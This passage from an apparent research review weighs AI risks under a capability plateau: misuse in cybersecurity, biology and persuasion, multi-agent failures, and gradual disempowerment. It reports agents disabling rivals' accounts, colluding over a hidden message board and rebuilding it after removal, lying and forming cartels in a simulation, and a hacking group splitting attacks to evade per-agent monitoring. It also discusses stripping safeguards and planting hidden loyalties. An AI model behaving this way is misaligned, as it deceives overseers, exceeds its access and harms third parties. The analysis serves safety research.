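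This is an adaptation buffer under unusually good conditions, because few people know the methods and a replacement already exists. But two leading AI companies need months to change their own systems, and a hospital or a small bank will probably need longer. If other developers' models are only months behind, some organisations will still be using the weak algorithms when outsiders can find the flaws. Switching also won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, if the weaknesses affect the encryption used on them.

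Mathematical discoveries spread differently from models. Someone who learns how an attack works may not need AI to carry it out, so restricting access to a model gives no protection once the method leaks. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could.

The new algorithms may themselves need replacing. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. A second attack worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Organisations that are replacing their cryptography anyway would do well to make the next replacement easier.

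### Biology

In biology, the main risk is that AI could reduce the knowledge people need to cause harm. Toner thought that models able to help novices create known pathogens were already clearly foreseeable when she wrote, so the buffer for that ability had begun. She cites OpenAI's assessment of its Deep Research system, in which the company described its models as on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help.

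Kapoor and Narayanan reply that attackers need not only information but also materials, equipment, and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Each requirement gives defenders a chance to intervene. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can look for gaps in these controls. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

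Screening has to cover nearly every supplier to work well. If the companies that fill 95% of orders screen them, an attacker can still order from one of the others. A plateau would give governments time to close such gaps and to carry out Toner's slower proposals, which include broad-spectrum antivirals, stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and factories that can quickly increase vaccine production.

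The evidence on biological misuse is weaker than the evidence on cyberattacks. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but no ethical experiment can show whether AI would help someone complete a biological attack. Researchers have to substitute written tests and harmless laboratory tasks. Scores on these may overstate the danger if practical skill is the real obstacle, or understate it if the testers were worse at using AI than a determined attacker would be.

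### Persuasion

Persuasion has better experimental evidence than either of the other two domains, but the results are mixed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

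The 56 human persuaders were elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
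| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell when claims were false. An advantage based on volume probably does not require the best model, so it should spread quickly to cheap ones.

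In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. But five to ten months after the opinion experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

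All these participants had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of those groups also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

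Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21 points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics for everyone. Even then, the share reached only 60%. If the whole effect came from those people, it was about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, in which people heard a long argument rather than a passing remark.

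The difficulty of getting people into persuasive conversations therefore limits AI persuasion. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion in the real world. That could change even if models don't improve. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in this year's midterm elections experimented with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. For a campaign, the relevant comparison is with the advertising it already buys. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found, again in survey experiments, that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

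In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because people were already close to the limit of what is possible. The debaters' defeat is strong evidence against that reasoning, at least for text. But these results don't refute the prediction itself, because changing an opinion requires no sacrifice and people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made the same objection to an earlier test that involved giving up £20. Nobody has yet shown that AI is better than a skilled fraudster at talking people out of their savings.

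Their claim that safeguards inside the model are inherently brittle seems too broad when applied to persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models that were allowed to lie could increase belief in a theory as well as reduce it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting one, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to try. However, anyone running an open-weight model can delete that instruction.

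### What alignment researchers can contribute

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to survive attempts to remove it through further training. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests only in the late stages of training, and a modest amount of extra training can undo this. Leaving dangerous specialist material out of the original training data is more promising, because the model then has no hidden ability for extra training to restore. This works better for biology than for cybersecurity, where attack skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Researchers can test such a safeguard by asking a skilled team to defeat it and recording the resources the team uses.

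The falling price of training limits what any such safeguard can achieve. If removing the safeguard costs $10 million but training an equally capable model without one costs only $4.6 million, the safeguard no longer stops a well-funded attacker. It may still stop everyone who can't afford $4.6 million, provided nobody releases an unprotected model of the same ability. Work on these safeguards is therefore most valuable early in a plateau, before many unprotected models of that ability exist.

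Tests of uplift measure how much AI helps real users do something harmful, compared with the tools they already have. In a typical trial, researchers randomly give half the participants access to a model and set everyone a harmless task that needs similar skills. Suppose 5% succeed without AI and 15% succeed with it. A trial would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, so small trials can miss a tripling of the success rate. During a plateau, the results would stay relevant for years, though researchers would have to repeat the trials as users became more skilled and tools improved. The persuasion experiments are also a reason to test how people behave when nobody has assigned them the task.

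Misuse is hard to detect mainly because it is rare. If ten users in a million are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Each step of a phishing campaign may look innocent by itself, so better detectors could look for patterns across many requests and accounts, but they would have to do so without exposing everyone's private conversations. Models that people run at home have no accounts to monitor, so researchers would need to work with the banks, email providers and DNA suppliers that attackers still have to use.

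An AI tool that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in somebody else's, so it can help attackers as well as defenders. Tools that repair flaws are safer to share. Repair is also the slower step in many organisations, because they hesitate to install a fix that might stop a hospital's scanners or a factory's machines from working. Researchers could build agents that write fixes, test them on a copy of the system and show why nothing else will break. For a school or a small utility with one part-time administrator, these agents would probably prevent more damage than a better tool for finding flaws.

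## Preventing failures among many interacting agents

Suppose the owners of two petrol stations each tell a pricing agent to earn as much as it can within the law. Both agents learn that if one cuts its price, the other will too, so neither does, and drivers pay more. Each agent has done what its owner wanted, without making a mistake or helping a criminal.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent is not enough once agents interact, because the people behind them may want incompatible things and because tolerable errors can compound. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and tested how many factual questions about the originals it could still answer. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers with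 each rewrite is enough to cause that drop, and someone who checked a single rewrite might well have accepted a loss that small.

People can also divide a harmful job into tasks that look harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into such tasks and hand them to other Claude agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites evidence that monitoring each agent separately fails against this method. Similarly, safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or information leaks between agents, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

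### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as models get better at communicating. If capability plateaus, people would have to write more of the shared conventions themselves.

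Agents with different goals are in conflict when they end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In a typical case, agents share a resource, each gains by taking a little more, the others respond by taking more too, and the resource collapses. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark called GovSim, in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models tested, the resource survived only 54% of the time.

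More recent models can sabotage one another over which programming language to use. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had three copies of a model convert the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater ability did not fully prevent the conflict, because the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce.

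Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Anthropic found the same tendency in a simulated market with three to eight agents as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

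Agents have also colluded in ways that affected a real company. Anderson reports that during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents meant to work separately set up a hidden message board and shared methods of breaking into Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing it. OpenAI once cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident is weak evidence of how far such behaviour would spread in normal use.

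### What groups can do that their members cannot

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general ability at the human level might first appear in a network of narrower agents that trade tasks. In their example, one agent produces a financial report by asking a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them in code, then writing up the results. None of the agents could produce the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to favour such networks, because a specialised agent that is good enough is usually cheaper than the best general model.

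Groups of models could therefore keep gaining abilities after individual models plateau. A better way of dividing up tasks might suddenly make a whole network more capable, even if no model had changed. Developers could easily miss this, because each agent would score the same as before on its own tests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups routinely complete but no single member can, and for clusters of agents that keep working together closely.

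The best evidence comes from Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, in which agents turned a famous proof into code that a computer can check step by step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. Anthropic solved this by moving them to a platform with a shared map of what remained to prove. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents then finished in 11 days, after proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

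In November, 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a third as much text and no researcher directing them. If the earlier "dozens" of agents numbered about 50, 20 times as many agents worked about nine times as fast. But the new agents also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof, so the larger team doesn't explain all of the improvement.

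Mathematics is also unusually easy to divide into parts and check. Dividing the work can't make up for a skill that all of a group's members lack and none can recognise, such as judging which research is worth doing. Tomašev and colleagues' argument is strongest for work with separate, checkable parts and remains a hypothesis for general ability.

### Where more agents stop helping

Extra agents help most when they can work on separate problems. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, compared with 21 for agents working independently, but used about four times as much text. About half of their finds were outside the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within that code, the two groups found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so the forum still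 had some value.

Teams do worse when members depend on one another's work. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game in 12 hours, and every team's game was bad. As teams of the older models grew, they combined a much smaller share of their members' work into the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided clashes mostly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files heavily and still combined most of their work.

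Communication is one reason for these limits. If every agent reads a message from every other, 10 agents read 90 messages in each round and 1,000 agents read 999,000. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the amount of text grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance peaked and then fell. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 to 20 agents cut efficiency from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 44.6% to 18.4% for o3. The 1,000 mathematical agents avoided much of this communication by claiming tasks and sharing notes in a database.

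A larger team may simply leave members idle. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) let agents organise themselves and found no significant difference in quality between 64 agents and 256. At 256, about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing.

Shared blind spots also limit how much extra agents help. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors of N agents have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. If ρ is 0.1, 16 agents are equivalent to about 6 independent ones, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than 10. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones.

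A group can even do worse than one of its members would alone with the same information. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the right choice depended on facts that only individual agents had. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. Unless the task needs several agents, giving one agent all the information may be cheaper and safer.

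### When every copy has the same flaw

Suppose 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days, independently. About 10 will fail on a typical day, and the chance that 50 or more fail on the same day is less than one in a billion billion. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same model, which has a flaw that some event triggers on 1% of days. All 1,000 will fail together on those days, and none will fail on the others.

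Both groups average 10 failures a day, and testing any single agent from either group gives the same 1% failure rate. Hospital staff could take over the work of 10 failed agents, but not of 1,000. So emergency planners need to know how often agents fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

Copies of a model behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared program the same name. In another, agents competing for limited computing time all flooded the system with automatic requests. One run had 2.4 million requests, and only 117 jobs got through. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude.

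Agents can also fail together by reacting to one another. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that, according to later studies, high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash, but that they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The programs did not need to share a bug to make the crash worse, because each one's trades moved the prices to which the others responded. In a population of identical agents, a shared flaw could start a crash and their similar reactions could deepen it.

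### What the remedies cost and how to test them

Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection because they think no single measure is likely to be enough. Many of the layers depend on knowing who owns each agent. They want every agent to have an identity that nobody can forge, linked to a legal owner, and a record of its actions in which each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so that changing an old entry would break every later code. This system uses storage and reduces privacy, and whoever controls the central register gains a lot of power. Agents can copy themselves or create helpers, so the identity has to carry over to the copies and helpers. To test the system, researchers could stage a harmful chain of transactions and measure how often and how quickly investigators trace it to the right owner.

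Liability gives owners a reason to prevent harm, but courts may not find anyone liable. They often ask whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the user nor the developer could have expected what an agent did, perhaps neither is liable. If several agents contributed, courts could let the victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible owners. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists identifying which agent caused the harm as an unsolved problem. Strict rules would also raise insurance premiums and might drive out small firms. Liability is working if victims get paid and if owners with worse safety records pay more for insurance.

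Limits on the speed of transactions give people and monitoring systems time to react. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents. At a tenth of a cent per request, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's queue would have cost $2,400, while an agent that asked once would have paid a tenth of a cent. But a fee also penalises honest services that need to exchange many messages. Operators can run the same workload with and without the fee and compare how many jobs get done, because a drop in requests alone would be weak evidence that the fee works.

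Using different models makes a total failure less likely but a partial one more likely. If the 1,000 agents were split equally among ten models with independent flaws, at least one group of 100 would fail on about 9.6% of days, whereas all 1,000 would fail on 1% of days if they shared one model. More than one group would fail on only about 0.4% of days. However, the organisation would have to maintain ten systems, some of them worse than the best, and agents with different habits may miscoordinate like the two driving models. Ten brands may also protect against failure much less than ten independent models would, because their blind spots overlap. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a method for estimating from a small pilot how many agents in a team add independent evidence. Anderson argues that diversity matters especially for monitors, which should come from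 a different model family than the agents they watch.

Before agents enter a real market, developers can test them in a simulated one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents for higher-risk sectors may need to start in a sealed simulation, with no effect on the outside world. Large simulations are expensive and sealed ones are less realistic, but simulations have already been useful. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds. Anthropic traced this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8, according to Anderson. The best check on a simulation is to record its predictions and compare them with the results of a small real launch.

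Circuit breakers slow or stop agents when activity crosses a threshold. They have to be automatic because failures can spread faster than people can respond. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. If each affected agent passes the instructions to one more agent per round, they reach a million agents in 20 rounds. Circuit breakers also interrupt useful work, sometimes because of false alarms. Agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping thresholds hidden and changing them. Surprise drills can measure how long it takes for every process to stop, including tasks that an agent has passed to others. Drills should also check whether the activity resumes, since OpenAI's agents re-established their message board after losing it.

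### Whether ordinary regulation already covers this

Governments have long regulated large numbers of self-interested actors. Competition authorities prosecute cartels, stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, and company law holds a firm responsible for what its employees do together. Tomašev and colleagues borrow most of their remedies from such rules. Where one operator runs a market and knows who is trading, existing regulation may need little more than better tools and faster halts.

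It covers other situations much less well. Cartel law usually looks for an agreement, and agents that match prices by watching public listings have not made one. Agents that meet on the open internet have no exchange to halt them. Safety testing still concentrates on single models. Anderson could name only two exceptions in the documents developers publish with new models: some basic tests of Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena. The flash crash happened even though the market was heavily regulated and the trading programs were far simpler than today's agents.

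A plateau could make companies even less willing to close these gaps on their own. A developer that is far ahead can afford some extra cost for safety. In a long plateau, competitors catch up, and a company whose agents cost 10% more because of their safeguards may lose customers to one without them. But a plateau would also give people time to learn from small accidents. How much safeguards cost may decide which effect is stronger. Most companies might accept a safeguard that adds 1% to running costs, but few would accept one that doubles them.

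Research that makes safeguards cheaper, or shows which ones work, is especially useful when many developers compete. In O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues' *Expert Survey* (2025) of 53 experts, research on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly. Even some of the top-ranked topics had only three or four ratings, so the exact order means little. The survey recommends test environments for many agents, which funders could support with less than $10 million over two years. Like other tests, these environments would stay useful for longer if capability plateaued.

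## Keeping humans influential as AI takes over more work

When a company replaces staff with AI agents, its competitors may have to do the same to match its prices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many such decisions could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system disobeys and nobody plans it.

### The argument in six steps

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
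2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought. A government that neglects its citizens' health and education ends up with fewer capable taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as videos that keep teenagers awake. With AI, companies can pursue those rewards more effectively.
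5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, new laws then make automation easier, and people who grow up with it come to see it as normal.
6. If all three systems drift far enough, people can no longer correct any of them. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, because people might eventually be unable to secure even what they need to live.

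Most of the argument rests on the claim that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. An employer needs labour, a government needs taxes and obedience, and a broadcaster needs an audience, so each has to offer something in return. It is hard to judge how much this dependence matters, because no modern society has existed without it.

States that live on oil money are the closest precedent for a future government that taxes AI instead of workers and so has less reason to look after its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it claims that most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which gives its citizens a fairly high standard of living but little political say. The Saudi case suggests that people can lose influence without becoming poor.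 Norway also earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. This supports the paper's main recommendation, to tax AI before governments lose their incentive to do so.

### How capable the AI would have to be

| What has to happen | AI it would take | Possible at today's level? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some occupations shrink | Cheap AI for routine work, with people for the hard cases | Yes |
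| Most workers lose their bargaining power | AI and robots that compete with people at nearly every job, including the jobs displaced workers move to | No |
| AI makes most popular culture | Cheap, fluent text, images and video | Largely |
| Officials approve whatever AI recommends | AI that is right often enough for people to stop checking | In some offices |
| Governments stop needing taxpayers and soldiers | AI that earns most of a country's income and can police its people | No, though mass surveillance is possible |
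| People cannot take back control | No further ability, only lost skills and services that fail without AI | After years of dependence |

A plateau at today's level would probably prevent the most extreme outcome. AI agents still need help when a goal is vague, and robots can't do most physical jobs, so employers and governments would continue to need many people.

People could still lose a lot of influence over culture and administration. If AI had drafted every decision at a disability benefits office for fifteen years, few employees would ever have decided a case alone, and managers could not switch the system off without leaving thousands of claimants waiting. This kind of dependence grows with time even if AI never improves.

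### Why partial automation can leave workers strong

Workers' share of national income is a rough measure of how much the economy relies on them. That share depends heavily on whether AI replaces human work or makes it more valuable, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, and firms respond by using 2% more AI per hour of human work, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, because extra AI is of little use without people to direct it, the elasticity is 0.5.

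Suppose a simple economy produces everything from AI and human work, gives the two equal weight, and pays each according to what one more unit of it adds to output. When the amounts of AI and human work are equal, workers receive half of all income. If the amount of AI then grows to ten times the amount of human work, workers' share becomes 1/(1 + 10^r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work.

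With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so AI's owners get 10^−1, or 0.1, for every 1 unit of income that goes to workers. Workers therefore receive about 91% of the income. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so AI's owners get 10^0.5, or about 3.16, for every 1 unit that goes to workers, and the workers' share falls to about 24%.

If a bakery gets ten times as many ovens but has the same number of bakers, it has to compete for bakers, and their pay goes up. If the new ovens can bake without bakers, most of the extra income goes to the ovens' owners.

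| Amount of AI relative to human work | Workers' share, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% | 50% | 24% |
| 100 times | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 50% | 3% |

During a plateau, AI would keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, which would move the economy down this table. Whether that helps or hurts workers depends on the elasticity, shown in the columns. Tasks that AI can't do keep the elasticity low, and a plateau would preserve many of them. But companies would also have years to reorganise work to need fewer of those tasks. If that raised AI's weight in production from one half to nine tenths, workers' share with ten times as much AI would fall from 91% to 53% at the low elasticity, and from 24% to 3% at the high one.

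Wages are a poor warning sign that people are becoming less necessary to the economy, because they can rise while workers' share of income falls. In the example with an elasticity of 2, workers' share halves, but total output grows more than fourfold, so wages roughly double. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar path, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse. A plateau might stop the economy partway along this path, leaving people richer than before but less necessary.

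A high share for workers as a group can also be divided very unequally. Most of the 91% could go to a few specialists whom AI makes more productive, leaving everyone else with little bargaining power.

### How far it has gone

Call centres are among the places where AI is most likely to replace people. According to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, global employment in call centres is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the eight most recent, and the latest drop is the steepest.

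The decline in call-centre employment started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but this does not prove that chatbots caused it. Data from middle-income countries are more persuasive. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment in these countries grew in step with other office work. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump can't explain the change.

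The Philippines seems to contradict this. Its call-centre workforce nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million (Outsource Accelerator, *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*), and its outsourcing sector was reportedly still growing in August (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). But much of the workforce growth came before chatbots, and Philippine employment can rise while the world total falls if companies move work there from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI may be making it easier to trade labour across languages. An early AI translation feature on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%. AI might therefore replace a call-centre worker in Ohio while making one in Manila more valuable.

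Employment figures also don't show what happens to people who find another job. Revelio Labs found that half of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change occupation move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

None of this measures influence directly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Who's in Charge?*, which studies how people hand over their judgment. Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might come to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. Losing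 a skill doesn't count by itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is just as able to go where they want.

The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some people asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner dozens of times in one conversation and apparently sent its answers word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

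Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, so a change in who sends ratings could have produced it. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train models on such ratings may be rewarding the behaviour that weakens users' judgment. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

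The study covers single conversations with one company's assistant and mostly measures the potential for harm. It can't show whether someone who consults Claude every day for five years becomes less able to make decisions alone. If AI capability plateaus, that is the more important question, and answering it would require following the same people for years.

### Votes, property and truthful advisers

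Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, raises several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough. People who earn no wages could still own companies and chips. If AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax it at over 50% and give the money to people. As long as people have the money, they also decide which films, songs and ideas succeed, even if AI makes them all. If AI is truthful, it will warn people that they are losing control while they can still act.

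Property does more to protect the influence of humanity as a whole than that of most individuals, because most families own little and Davidson himself expects ownership to become much more concentrated. Property and benefits also depend on the state continuing to enforce them. One change in the law can take everything from someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits, whereas a worker who loses their savings can still live on their wages.

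Consumers' power over culture is limited too, because culture shapes what they want. The evidence that AI can exploit this is weak so far. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed people's political opinions, though that is little evidence of how AI companions would affect children who grow up with them.

Davidson thinks governments could restrain harmful competition because only a few companies and states lead in AI. A plateau would make this harder by giving slower developers time to catch up. To make the best case that everyone, including the elite, could lose power, he imagines about 20 companies that build leading models, hundreds more that adapt them, and customers who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. A long plateau with capable open-weight models would be fairly similar to this scenario.

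He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. He expects millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment and either fix the problem or turn out to be dangerous in a more familiar way. In a plateau those systems wouldn't exist, so assistants that mostly do as they're told but slant their answers to please their users or makers could remain in use for decades. A plateau would leave more work for people, which weakens the case for gradual disempowerment, but it would also remove the help Davidson expects, which strengthens the case.

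In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people will fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and no unions, protest movements or political parties pushing the other way. He adds that people also respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could therefore set off serious conflict before AI can do most jobs. If AI capability plateaus, countries might pass strict laws against a kind of AI that then doesn't arrive.

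History supports Jedlička's view that people resist, but resistance works best when the other side needs something from the people resisting. A strike by train drivers stops the trains only if nobody else can drive them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI removes this leverage, so the two positions conflict mainly over timing. Jedlička's objection is strong in a plateau that leaves many jobs to people, but weaker in offices and industries where AI has already replaced nearly everyone.

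### When a few people control the AI

Davidson guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either a small group gaining most of the power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. Power could concentrate slowly, as wealth and political access shift to people who own AI, or a leader could use AI to seize power deliberately.

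A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, and some of them may refuse orders. Replacing them with AI systems that follow every order removes that check, so alignment in the narrow sense of obedience can make a coup easier.

Today's AI could already let a government carry out mass surveillance with far fewer people. In a country where 50 million people each send 40 messages a day, reading everything means reading 2 billion messages a day. If one clerk reads 5,000 a day, that takes 400,000 clerks, any of whom might leak the programme or warn a friend. If AI can read a message for a hundredth of a cent, the same work costs $200,000 a day and needs only a small technical staff. The AI would make many mistakes, but a government that wants to frighten people may not care.

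Replacing soldiers is much harder, because it takes robots and weapons that work reliably when people try to sabotage them. If AI plateaued at today's level, coup leaders would therefore still need human troops for some time. A plateau would also shrink any single company's lead, as competitors and opposition groups got AI of similar ability. A government's control of data centres, the army and the courts wouldn't shrink in the same way.

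Alignment researchers can help by learning to detect hidden loyalties. Someone inside a company could train a model to serve its users normally but favour one person when it matters. As with other hidden aims, researchers could practise on models with a planted loyalty, with access to the training data in some trials but not others. Developers also have to decide which government orders a model should refuse. A rule against helping anyone seize power illegally is a sensible start, but it fails if the person giving the orders has already changed the law to allow it.

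### Measuring and protecting influence

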